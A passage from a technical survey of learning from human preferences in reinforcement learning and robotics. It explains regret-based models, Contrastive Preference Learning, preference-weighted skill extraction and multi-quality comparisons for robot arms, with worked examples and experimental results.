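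Like classical IRL, the regret model in principle requires solving the whole task again for every candidate reward, because V\* and Q\* depend on the reward being learned. Knox and colleagues instead estimated V\* and Q\* from a fixed set of policies computed in advance. This worked on a small grid with six reward features, but choosing suitable policies would be harder in a complex task.

### Learning without a separate reward model

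To stop errors in a reward model from carrying over to the policy, Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward model but kept the assumption of summed reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network to estimate Q(s, a), and the reward for a step follows from it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

Without discounting, if an action is worth 9 points in total and the next state is worth 7, the reward for that step must be 2. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss, so people's answers train Q directly. It also penalises large implied rewards, because adding a constant to all of them would not affect the loss but could make Q grow without limit. Without the penalty, the score on one Hopper data set fell from 74 to 10.

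On eight simulated data sets with human comparisons, IPL scored higher than a matching method with a reward model on two, within 5% of it on four and clearly lower on two. IPL used about a fifth fewer parameters, and its results varied less between training runs. Its main advantage is therefore its simplicity rather than the quality of its policies.

### Deriving a policy from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the regret model to remove reinforcement learning as well. Their derivation starts from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for acting unpredictably, with a weight α on this bonus. The best policy then chooses actions by the Boltzmann model:

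π\*(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q\*(s, a′)/α)

The value of a state, including the bonus, is

V\*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q\*(s, a′)/α)

The denominator of the policy is therefore exp(V\*(s)/α), and taking logarithms gives

α log π\*(a|s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is called the advantage of the action, and it is the action's regret with the sign reversed. The regret model can therefore use the policy's own probabilities in place of V\* and Q\*. Leaving out discounting, the loss for Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) is

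Loss = −Σ log σ(α Σ log π(a|s) over the preferred clip − α Σ log π(a|s) over the rejected clip)

Suppose α is 1 and each clip has three actions. The current policy would take the actions in clip A with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and those in clip B with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.125 for A and 0.05 for B, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.05), or about 71%. If the person does prefer A, training makes A's actions more probable and B's less probable. Behaviour cloning would only make the copied actions more probable.

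Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited answers that follow the regret model. No hidden constant remains, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. With limited data, however, the policy can shift probability to actions that appear in neither clip without changing the loss, as long as the log-probabilities of both clips fall by the same amount. The researchers therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum of log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that such a shift raises the loss.

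Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training chat models, is a special case of CPL in which both clips are single actions taken from the same state.

### CPL against behaviour cloning

The main test used six simulated robot-arm tasks, including pressing a button and picking an object out of a bin. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes of a policy that succeeded about half the time, and took 64-step clips from them. A simulated teacher compared the clips by regret, which it estimated using a policy that always succeeded.

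With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat two rival methods on five of the six tasks. One used behaviour cloning on all the clips and then on only the preferred ones. The other learned a reward model and used it to train a policy on the same recordings. CPL also consistently beat behaviour cloning trained on the best episodes, which the researchers had selected using the true reward.

Cloning the preferred clips uses the same judgements as CPL but leaves out the rejected clips. CPL's lead suggests that it helps to learn what *not* to do. The experiment included no human demonstrations, so it doesn't show how CPL compares with cloning a skilled human.

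When the policies learned from camera images and the teacher had compared every possible pair of clips, CPL beat the reward-model method on four tasks and tied on one. With fewer comparisons, the two did about equally well. Training took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with the reward-model method.

The teacher in these tests judged by regret, so the results do not show whether people do. Hejna and colleagues also used four data sets with only 100 or 500 human answers each, for simulated walking and hopping robots. To get enough comparisons, they trained a model to predict the human answers and used it to label more pairs. CPL scored higher than the reward-model method on three data sets but lower on the fourth, 48 to 72.

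Hejna and colleagues suspect that this was because the single annotator followed rules planned in advance rather than judging by regret. But IPL, which assumes people judge clips by summed reward, also did worse than its reward-model counterpart on the same data set, so the regret assumption may not be to blame.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to train safer policies. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, including to feedback on single reasoning steps.

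### Changing how people judge

A developer whose preference model doesn't match people's judgements can change the model or try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge, using the delivery-van game. They compared each intervention with a control group to test whether it moved answers significantly towards the intended model.

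| Intervention | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate the score | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching them in one game and testing them in another | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing people the scores is impractical, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching people to calculate regret seems to have tired them, and those who then moved to a new game found it harder to concentrate. In that game, regret still fitted the untaught control group's answers better than summed reward fitted the answers of the group taught to use it. People may therefore judge by something close to regret without instruction, which supports the earlier study.

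Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their answers towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Most of the interventions, including the second question, still led to better learned rewards. Teaching people to use summed reward in the original game was a clear exception and made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of answers based on summed reward.

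The groups were small, with about 40 people each for the displayed scores and only 9 or 10 for the other interventions. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment, mainly for inattention or poor understanding of the game.

Neither the original study nor these experiments involved chance, so they could not show whether people judge decisions or lucky outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. As before, asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" unexpectedly moved answers towards regret, although the researchers had meant the question to draw attention to where the van ended up.

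### Judging without knowing the best policy

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that people may not know what the best behaviour is. In their model, a person adds up the reward in the clip and estimates the reward that the policy she is watching would get afterwards, so she doesn't need to imagine how a perfect policy would continue. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar model, which Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024. In this model, the person relies on her own expectations about the last state.

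These models account for where a clip ends but not where it starts. In the gripper example, if both clips continued in the best possible way, clip A would total −4.5 and clip B −1.1. The models would then predict a 97% chance of preferring B, even higher than under summed reward. Ignoring the start does no harm when both clips start in the same state, but the method of Assmus and colleagues also compares clips that start in different states. Knox and colleagues had tested a similar model on their human data, and the rewards they learned with it were never better than those learned with regret.

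*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) keeps the comparison with the best policy but argues that CPL measures the wrong thing. CPL scores each action as if the best policy would take over afterwards, but the policy that made the clip might waste a good position. The paper therefore defines regret as V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the total reward expected from taking the action and then following the clip's own policy π. If the clips come from several policies and aren't labeled, the program can attribute a weak policy's poor results to bad luck. The paper's method labels every clip with its policy, and it significantly improved learning from recorded data in simulated control tasks. The labels are easy to add when a program generated the clips, but recordings of people don't come with a known policy.

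## Skills for a kitchen robot extracted with preference labels

The methods described so far use people's judgements to learn a reward, or a policy that picks one small action at a time. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also uses judgements earlier, to decide which movements the policy can choose from. Its method, SkiP, extracts short reusable movements, called skills, from recordings of mixed quality, then trains a simulated kitchen robot to combine these skills into longer tasks.

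Skills help because long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. A robot that picks every motor command separately will rarely move a kettle by chance, so comparing clips of its early attempts reveals little, as in Montezuma's Revenge. If each choice triggers a ten-step movement, a 200-step task takes only 20 choices. When the movements come from good demonstrations, even random choices produce purposeful motion.

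### How a program extracts skills

SkiP uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses ten steps of a recorded trajectory into a short list of numbers, the code z. The decoder takes the code and the state in which the movement starts, and outputs ten actions. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

Loss(clip) = error in the reconstructed actions + β × penalty for unusual codes

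The weight β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. A policy that picks a code from that range will then usually get a movement resembling one in the recordings.

The result is a behavioural prior, a probability distribution over movements that favours those common in the data. SkiP builds on SPiRL, which Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) introduced in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. A large data set contains more skills than a new policy can try, so SPiRL also learns which ones are promising.

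A behavioural prior reproduces bad data as accurately as good data. If half the recordings show an arm waving at random, about half the skills it learns will be random waving. Earlier methods avoided this by using only clean expert demonstrations.

### Weighting the recordings by preference

In SkiP's first phase, a person labels each of a small share of the trajectories as preferred or not, rather than comparing trajectories with each other. A classifier learns from these labels to predict P, the probability that the person would label a given trajectory as preferred.

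The program then has to turn P into a weight. Wang and colleagues look for a new prior p that gives more probability to clips with a high score ω but stays close to p̄, the distribution in the data. The best compromise is

p(clip) ∝ p̄(clip) × exp(ω(clip) / T)

The temperature T controls how far p may depart from the data. SkiP uses ω = log P, so the weight becomes

exp(log P / T) = P^(1/T)

When T is 1, the weight is P, so SkiP multiplies each clip's autoencoder loss by P. By Bayes' rule, p is then the distribution of clips that the person would label as preferred.

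Suppose half the clips come from experts and half are random, and the classifier gives them P values of 0.95 and 0.05.

| Temperature T | Weight of an expert clip | Weight of a random clip | Experts' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 81% |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The experts' share of the weight also depends on the mixture of clips. If nine in ten clips were random, the same classifier with T = 1 would give the experts only 68%.

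This phase can only make good movements more common among the skills, so the recordings must contain some. Unlike T-REX, it doesn't extrapolate beyond the demonstrations, but the robot can still do new things by combining skills in a new order.

### Comparing sequences of skills

In the second phase, the policy picks a code based on the current state, the decoder carries out ten actions, and the policy picks again. The program learns the task from comparisons between clips, each containing five skill choices, or 50 steps of movement. A reward model R(s, z) scores each choice of skill z in state s. The program fits this model with the Bradley–Terry loss and, as in PEBBLE, recalculates the stored rewards whenever the model changes.

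Wang and colleagues tested SkiP on a simulated arm with a gripper. The six tasks each required one to three subtasks in a row, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The data set combined 601 expert trajectories with 601 from a policy that acted at random.

A simulated teacher gave all the judgements. For the first phase, it labelled 120 trajectories, about a tenth of the data, as structured or noisy. For the second phase, it preferred the clip that made more progress towards the finished state. In the previous section's gripper example, this teacher would choose the clip that moves towards the goal, as the regret model predicts.

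The researchers compared SkiP with three methods that had access to better information.

| Method | Demonstrations | What the policy chooses | How it learns the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkiP | Expert and random, with 120 labels | Ten-step skills | Comparisons |
| SPiRL, the "oracle" | Expert only | Ten-step skills | True reward |
| Flat Prior | Expert only | Single actions | True reward |
| PEBBLE after behaviour cloning | Expert only | Single actions | Comparisons |

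SkiP eventually matched the oracle on five of the six tasks. It needed 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most tasks, and three times as many labels made little difference. The two methods that chose single actions did worse, although both had clean demonstrations and one had the true reward. This suggests that most of SkiP's advantage over them came from using skills.

The labels in the first phase were essential, however. When the researchers extracted skills from the same mixed data without weights, the robot solved none of the six tasks, even though it later learned from the same kind of comparisons.

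They also replaced the comparisons in the second phase with success labels, which gave a skill 1 point if it completed a subtask and 0 otherwise. With the same number of queries, comparisons worked better on five of the six tasks, probably because a comparison can reward partial progress when neither clip completes a subtask.

These results provide little evidence of how well people would teach the robot. The simulated teacher could measure tiny differences in progress that a person watching a video might miss. Random motion is also about the easiest kind of bad data to recognise, which helps explain why 120 labels were enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that sorting fixed recordings is easier than judging a policy that keeps changing. Since half the data came from experts, SkiP shows how a few labels can make a mixed set of demonstrations usable, but it doesn't show how preferences could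 replace demonstrations.

### Which demonstrations to keep

Real recordings are harder to sort because people who steer a robot through a long, delicate task hesitate and make mistakes during otherwise useful demonstrations (*GR-RL*, 2025). *GR-RL* trains a model of task progress on the recordings, uses it to filter out harmful data, and then improves the policy further through trial and error on the robot.

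A person's idea of a good demonstration may also differ from what helps the robot, an objection that *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) raises against labels and rankings. For example, the robot may be unable to perform a movement that looks elegant. In simulated tests reported in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a selection method called Cupid produced more successful policies than rival methods, although the demonstrations it kept seemed lower in quality. Adding a measure of quality to Cupid helped when the data were mixed, but such measures could make policies worse in other settings.

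*Quality over Quantity* (2026) avoids preference labels by estimating how much each training example reduces the policy's error on a small set of good demonstrations. It adds up these estimates over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the best totals. On a real robot, success rates were up to 30% higher than with methods that selected demonstrations by their states and actions. Someone still has to provide the good demonstrations, which define the wanted behaviour much as SkiP's labels do.

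### Discovering skills without demonstrations

A robot can also develop skills by itself. Unsupervised skill discovery rewards the policy for behaving differently under each skill code, so that an observer could guess the code from the states the robot visits. Without guidance, many of the resulting skills are useless or dangerous.

*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (CDP; Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) uses comparisons to limit where the robot looks for skills. The program fits a reward model to the answers and rescales its predictions to between 0 and 1. States that score above a chosen threshold form the preferred region, and the program rewards the policy for finding distinct skills within it. The robot keeps exploring that region, which produces new clips to compare. CDP therefore influences skills as they develop, unlike SkiP, which selects among existing movements.

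In one test, a simulated teacher preferred that the two-legged HalfCheetah move backwards. When the program looked for differences in the robot's full state, the robot learned no relevant skills, because it could easily vary its many joint positions while standing still. When the program instead looked for differences in the last hidden layer of the reward model, where features that matter to the teacher should be prominent, the robot learned to run backwards at various speeds. The speeds varied more when the threshold was 0.5 than when it was 0.3 or 0.9.

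A preferred region doesn't guarantee that the robot gets there in an acceptable way. In a follow-up, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Their new method, HaSD, therefore applies the learned reward to the whole trajectory:

r = α × (reward learned from comparisons) + (reward for diverse movement)

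A larger α makes the skills more acceptable but less varied. An extended version takes α as an input to the policy, so a user can adjust it after training without answering more questions.

The researchers tested the skills in a simulated room with four hazardous areas. A second policy, which had no information about the hazards, had to reach random goals by choosing among the skills. The preference for avoiding hazards carried over to this policy through the skills. It reached 98.5% of the goals with an average safety cost of 6.7 when using HaSD's skills, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 when using skills learned without preferences.

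Most of the answers in these tests came from a known reward. With only 40 answers, HaSD's skills were about as poorly aligned as those learned without preferences. The researchers also answered 1,400 comparisons themselves in one hour, trained a reward model on their answers and used that model as the teacher. The results were similar, though noisier. No one outside the research team took part, and the answers did not depend on what the robot was doing during training.

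According to *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), comparisons are an inefficient way to learn a wide variety of skills, such as running, jumping and walking. Someone comparing a jump with a run has to say which is better, even though the robot should perhaps learn both. The paper's method instead has people name the behaviours, and rewards the robot for covering more of them.

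### Skills that carry over a shared preference

People who disagree about goals may still agree about safety. One user might want a robot to run fast and another might want it to stand still, but neither wants it to enter a forbidden area. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses this agreement to learn safe skills from many users' comparisons.

Lin and Brown's program starts without information about what each user wants. An encoder converts a set of one user's answers into a code, and a policy learns to behave as a user with that code would prefer. A skill in this method is therefore a whole policy, not a ten-step movement as in SkiP. For a new task, a higher-level policy selects among the codes to earn the task's reward, which does not measure safety. They proved that the combined behaviour is safe if every user prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe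 one, the number of answers is unlimited and each skill is optimal for its code.

One alternative is to learn a single reward from everybody's answers and add it to the new task's reward. However, the learned reward also includes the users' own goals, which can conflict with the new task. The table gives averages over six simulated environments. An oracle that knows the true safety rule has a reward of 1, and a policy that ignores safety has a cost of 1.

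| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Equal mix of that reward and one learned from all users | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned with a version of CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others, average reward fell by less than 0.02 with the skill-based method and by at least 0.1 with the mixed reward. But random errors in the answers made the robot less safe.

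Lin and Brown contrast their approach with SkiP, which still gets its skills from demonstrations. Their approach needed no human demonstrations, but the data already contained safe and competent behaviour, because the simulated users compared clips from policies that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, in some cases with the safety rule included.

### Rating a skill before the robot moves

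Engineers can also write the skills by hand and use human feedback only to teach the robot which to choose. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) gave a real Franka arm a small set of skills, including picking, placing and pushing. In their method, SEED, the policy picks a skill and its settings, such as where to grasp. A screen shows the plan on a camera image, and a person rates it as good or bad. The arm carries out only the plans rated good.

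A network learns to predict the ratings, and the policy learns to choose skills with high predicted ratings. The program doesn't add up the ratings of later choices, so the person rating a choice has to consider whether it helps with the rest of the task. For example, picking up a broom doesn't move any toys into the dustpan, but it deserves a good rating if the robot needs the broom to sweep.

With SEED, the arm learned to sweep up a toy, to put a toy in a drawer and close it, and to cook a sausage and place it in a bun. An older method, in which people rate every small motor command, never completed any of these tasks with the same number of ratings. Another method uses the same kind of skills as SEED but learns from task success and a hand-designed bonus instead of human feedback. On the first step of the sausage task, picking up the skillet, SEED averaged nine successes in 250 choices,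 and this method averaged one. The table shows how often a choice led to damage, an emergency stop or a failure that needed a manual reset.

| Task | Hand-designed feedback | SEED |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 8.50% | 1.11% |
| Putting away a toy | 1.19% | 0.40% |
| Cooking a sausage | 3.54% | 0.51% |

SEED provides stronger evidence about human teaching than SkiP does, because people taught a real robot. Each task had a single trainer, who taught the robot twice and did much better the second time. Like SkiP's first phase, SEED uses labels for single items. It needs no demonstrations, but the hand-written skills supply much of what demonstrations would otherwise teach, and the robot can do only what those skills cover.

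### Comparisons generated from a goal

*PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) uses preference-learning methods for a different purpose. The robot learns two policies at the same time. The upper policy sets a subgoal every 7 to 15 steps, and the lower policy tries to reach it. Early in training, the upper policy might send the gripper to the microwave handle, and the lower policy might fail to get there. The stored experience then makes a sensible subgoal look bad, even after the lower policy has improved.

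PIPER replaces the stored rewards with those of a reward model that depends only on the state and the subgoal. The model learns from comparisons of subgoal sequences, but a program rather than a person makes them, by checking which sequence reached the goal more often. Since most early sequences never reach the goal, the program also relabels them by replacing the goal with a state the robot visited. A further term favours subgoals that the lower policy can reach.

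Singh and colleagues report that PIPER achieved success rates above 50% on difficult simulated tasks where most other methods made little progress. Its lower policy also learned from one human demonstration on every task except a maze, including opening a microwave. The maze was the only task on which a competing method with hand-written skills beat PIPER.

The comparisons contain no information about what people want beyond the goal. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a person might prefer a path that doesn't bump into walls, and that their program would not detect this preference.

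### Using skills to ask clearer questions

When people do make the comparisons, skills can make the questions easier. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of simulated robots and found that people made more mistakes when the clips' true rewards were closer. The paper also shows that picking pairs by how much reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, favours these hard pairs if the models' errors are equally large for all clips.

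In S-EPOA, the robot first discovers a variety of skills without feedback. The method then estimates the total reward each skill would earn under the current reward model. To choose a question, it favors pairs of clips from different skills where the skills' estimated rewards differ widely and it is uncertain which clip the person will prefer.

The researchers tested this with a simulated teacher that answered at random when two trajectories had almost the same total reward. The table shows the share of questions the teacher could answer reliably.

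| Simulated task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% |

S-EPOA generally learned better than PEBBLE and three later methods when the teacher made such errors. But the test suits S-EPOA, because the teacher's errors depended on the total reward of whole trajectories, which is what S-EPOA estimates for each skill. The method also extends its training data by cutting labelled clips into shorter ones and by labelling more pairs itself when its reward model predicts the preference with high confidence. Without these additions, it did about as well as PEBBLE.

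In a small test, people answered 20 questions per run and found S-EPOA's pairs easier to tell apart than those of three other methods. But even on the simulated tasks, the teacher could not reliably answer more than half of S-EPOA's questions.

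## Real robot arms trained on comparisons along named qualities

S-EPOA makes questions easier by choosing pairs whose rewards differ widely. But a pair can also be hard to judge because each attempt is better in a different way. In one attempt, a robot might lift a slice of toast hygienically with a spatula and then drop it, while in the other it plates the toast neatly but grips it with its metal fingers. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people compare attempts separately on each quality, such as hygiene or speed. They tested their method, FPL, on a real arm against behaviour cloning and learning from ordinary comparisons.

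### Policies that start from many demonstrations

FPL fine-tunes π0.5, an existing vision-language-action (VLA) policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. Developers usually build a VLA policy by adding an action output to a vision-language model and training it on demonstrations of many tasks. The policy's first attempts at a new task are therefore rarely as aimless as those of Christiano's simulated robots, so people can make useful comparisons from the start.

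Most of these demonstrations come with instructions that name the task but not how to do it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a simulated benchmark in which an instruction can include a wish, such as keeping the arm away from the stove. The paper calls such a wish a preference, although nobody compares two trajectories. Without a wish, π0.5 completed 97.6% of the tasks. With a wish about the arm's motion, it still completed 97.5%, but its score for satisfying the wish was 24.4%. The other five VLA policies tested had also learned to finish tasks but mostly ignored requests about how to do them.

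### One answer for each quality

In FPL, an annotator watches two complete attempts side by side. For each quality, she marks the better attempt or calls them equal, and the program drops the equal answers. It fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, adding the quality as an input:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred | quality) − r(rejected | quality))

The sum runs over every pair and every quality judged for that pair, so the preferred attempt can change from one quality to the next. If the reward model scores the spatula attempt 2 points higher on hygiene and the neat attempt 1 point higher on plating, and the annotator agrees on both, the losses are 0.13 and 0.31. If she had to give one overall answer instead and chose the spatula attempt half the time, the loss for a single reward would be lowest when it scored the two attempts equally, at 0.69 per answer. Her overall answers would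 look noisy partly because she prefers a different attempt on each quality.

One network learns all the qualities. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" followed by images from the attempt. Because the quality is written in words, answers about "fast" can also improve the score for "speed". The reward for a trajectory ξ is a sum over time:

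r(ξ | quality) = Σ g(images up to step t, quality)

Each term g depends on everything the cameras have recorded so far, so the model can take into account that the toast fell earlier. In one recording of the robot setting a table, the scores for the plates, cup and cutlery changed around when the robot placed them. A reward learned from overall preferences instead jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening.

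### A policy that takes scores as input

FPL doesn't search for actions with a high reward. It scores every trajectory in the data on each of K chosen qualities and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, given those scores:

Loss = −Σ log π(a_t | s_t, quality 1: score 1, …, quality K: score K)

This is behaviour cloning with extra inputs. The program converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average and adds it to the written instruction. A training example might read "put the toast in the plate", followed by "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1". Failed attempts are useful too, because the policy learns from them which behaviour gets low scores. When the robot is in use, the user asks for high scores.

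The full training loop has five steps:

1. Collect demonstrations of mixed quality.
2. Have annotators compare pairs of trajectories on named qualities.
3. Train the reward model on all the answers so far.
4. Choose a list of qualities, merging synonyms, and train the policy on the scored trajectories.
5. Run the policy, add its attempts to the data and return to step 2.

FPL's policy copies actions from recorded attempts, so it has less opportunity than Ibarz and colleagues' policies to exploit errors in the reward model. However, it can't be expected to perform well when given target scores far above any in the data, and Torne and colleagues still had to choose suitable targets by hand.

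### Results on four real tasks

A Franka robot arm with two cameras had to set a table, move toast from a tray to a plate, fold a pair of shorts three times and put a cube in one of three bowls. The researchers ran each method 20 times per task. Plain cloning used only the original demonstrations, and filtered cloning added the successful later attempts. The two single-preference methods trained the policy as FPL did, but on one overall score. One had as many video pairs as FPL, and the other was meant to have as many answers.

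| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered cloning | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Single preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Single preferences, more answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL beat the next best method, filtered cloning, by 38 percentage points, but the cube task inflates this lead. The written instruction for that task did not specify which bowl was meant, and FPL's policy learned this from a separate score for each bowl. The other methods had no such input, and their results are close to the one in three expected from guessing. Without the cube task, FPL averages 73% and filtered cloning 40%, a lead of 33 points.

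The extra data FPL learned from explains little of this lead. FPL trained on its own later attempts, which plain cloning never saw, but adding the successful ones to cloning raised its average by only 6 points. This filtered cloning discards the failures, which FPL uses, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the failures mattered. But the single-preference methods also learned from both good and bad trajectories, by conditioning on a score, and they did no better than filtered cloning.

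On the real arm, comparisons worked better than cloning only when people judged separate qualities. On the toast task, training on overall preferences did worse than plain cloning, which the researchers attribute to conflicts like the one between hygiene and dropping. The experiment doesn't establish that the answers had to be comparisons, because nobody tried rating each attempt on each quality or spending the annotators' time on more demonstrations. Three of the researchers worked on collecting the preferences themselves, so it is also unknown how well the method works with other people's answers.

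### Combining qualities in simulation

Two simulated tasks help separate the effect of the named qualities from the effect of the policy training. In object rearrangement, a robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. In many of the 300 demonstrations, the robot dropped an item or placed the items in the wrong order. People compared 70 pairs on five qualities.

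In the bimodal square task, the robot had to place a square nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations for the left peg included fast and slow ones, but those for the right peg were all slow. The researchers then tested the same policies on the left peg. Throughput in the table corresponds to the number of successes per 300 steps, so it combines success and speed.

| Method | Object rearrangement, success | Right peg, throughput | Left peg, throughput |
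|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Filtered cloning | 9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Cloning weighted by the average of FPL's scores | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Single preferences | 73–79% | 0.67–0.73 | 0.74–0.78 |
| FPL | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |

On object rearrangement, training on single preferences achieved most of FPL's gain over cloning, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. Weighted cloning used the same kind of reward model as FPL but reached only 18%, so how the policy used the scores mattered more here than how many qualities people judged. Conditioning a policy on a score was not enough by itself, because a policy conditioned on a score derived only from success and elapsed time reached 17%.

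No demonstration in the peg task was both fast and on the right-hand peg, but FPL placed the nut there in about 253 steps. The single-preference policies took more than 390 steps and had no higher throughput than cloning. FPL scores speed and peg choice separately, so its policy could learn what a high score for speed meant from demonstrations on the left-hand peg and combine it with a high score for the right-hand peg. A single overall score mixes the two, so a user can't ask for one without affecting the other.

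FPL recombined what its demonstrations had shown separately, whereas T-REX extrapolates beyond its demonstrations. The test involved only two qualities, and the simulated version used a fixed output for each quality instead of a language model.

### What the extra answers cost

People spend most of a comparison watching the videos. FPL spreads that time over several answers about the same pair, and people gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast as in ordinary comparisons. At this rate, however, five answers about one pair take about 2.7 times as long as one overall answer.

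Annotators made up their own qualities only for some tasks, despite the method's name. The researchers fixed the list in advance for the table, shorts and cube. For the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, using 41 labels that fell into six topics. The policy used five qualities. Choosing the qualities still takes judgement, and the finished policy accepts only qualities on its list. The criteria can change between rounds, though. For the shorts, annotators first focused on whether each fold happened, and later on wrinkles and alignment.

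### Comparisons made by a program

FPL needs a person to watch every pair. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, instead had a program rank the attempts of OpenVLA, another VLA policy. A vision-language model divides each task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The program then scores every attempt:

score = λ₁ × (log-probability under the policy) + λ₂ × exp(−total cost) + λ₃ × (1 if it succeeded, otherwise 0)

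The first term favours attempts that the policy itself considers likely. The program pairs the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest-scoring ones and trains the policy directly on the pairs, much as CPL does. GRAPE differs from CPL in measuring each probability relative to the original cloned policy, π_ref:

Loss = −Σ log σ(β [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

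If training has doubled the probability of the preferred attempt and halved that of the rejected one, the formula with β = 1 gives an 80% chance of the observed preference. The policy then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials on a real robot across 30 tasks. OpenVLA fine-tuned on demonstrations succeeded in 32.3%, and GRAPE in 50.3%. GRAPE also learned from new attempts, and the researchers didn't include a filtered-cloning baseline, so the extra data may account for part of the gain. In simulation, pairing random successes with random failures averaged 34.6%, compared with 43.1% for the full score, so ranking by more than success helped.

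Changing the cost functions produced policies with different priorities. The table gives results from the real robot.

| Policy | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from demonstrations | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |

The efficient version was faster but collided more often than the cloned policy. As with a hand-written reward, a person still has to decide how to weigh speed against collisions. GRAPE supplemented demonstrations with practice that a program could grade, but the grades contained no information about preferences missing from the cost functions.

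In *JevVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a smaller adjustment that left the original policy unchanged. They trained a network of about 80,000 parameters to prefer some of the policy's proposed actions over others, using labels based on the actions' results, expert corrections or closeness to demonstrations. Success rates rose by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on five simulated benchmarks.

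### An expert's ratings of peeled apples

FPL and GRAPE both added new attempts to their demonstrations, whereas Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, added only judgements. Their robot arm peeled fruit and vegetables. People mostly agree on what counts as failure in this task, but a good peel is hard to define. They recorded 150 demonstrations of single strokes for apples and 200 for potatoes, and trained a policy to copy them.

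One expert then rated the same demonstrations instead of comparing them. The expert assigned the peel's thickness in each short stretch of a stroke to one of six categories and scored the whole stroke from 0 to 9. A reward model learned to predict a weighted sum of the two ratings. It ranked more than 90% of pairs of new strokes in the same order as the expert.

A second network learned small corrections to the cloned policy, using cloning in which each step had the weight

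exp(β × reward) / average of exp(β × reward)

With β = 2, for example, a step with a reward of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as a step with a reward of 0. SkiP weights its recordings in a similar way, but only to extract skills.
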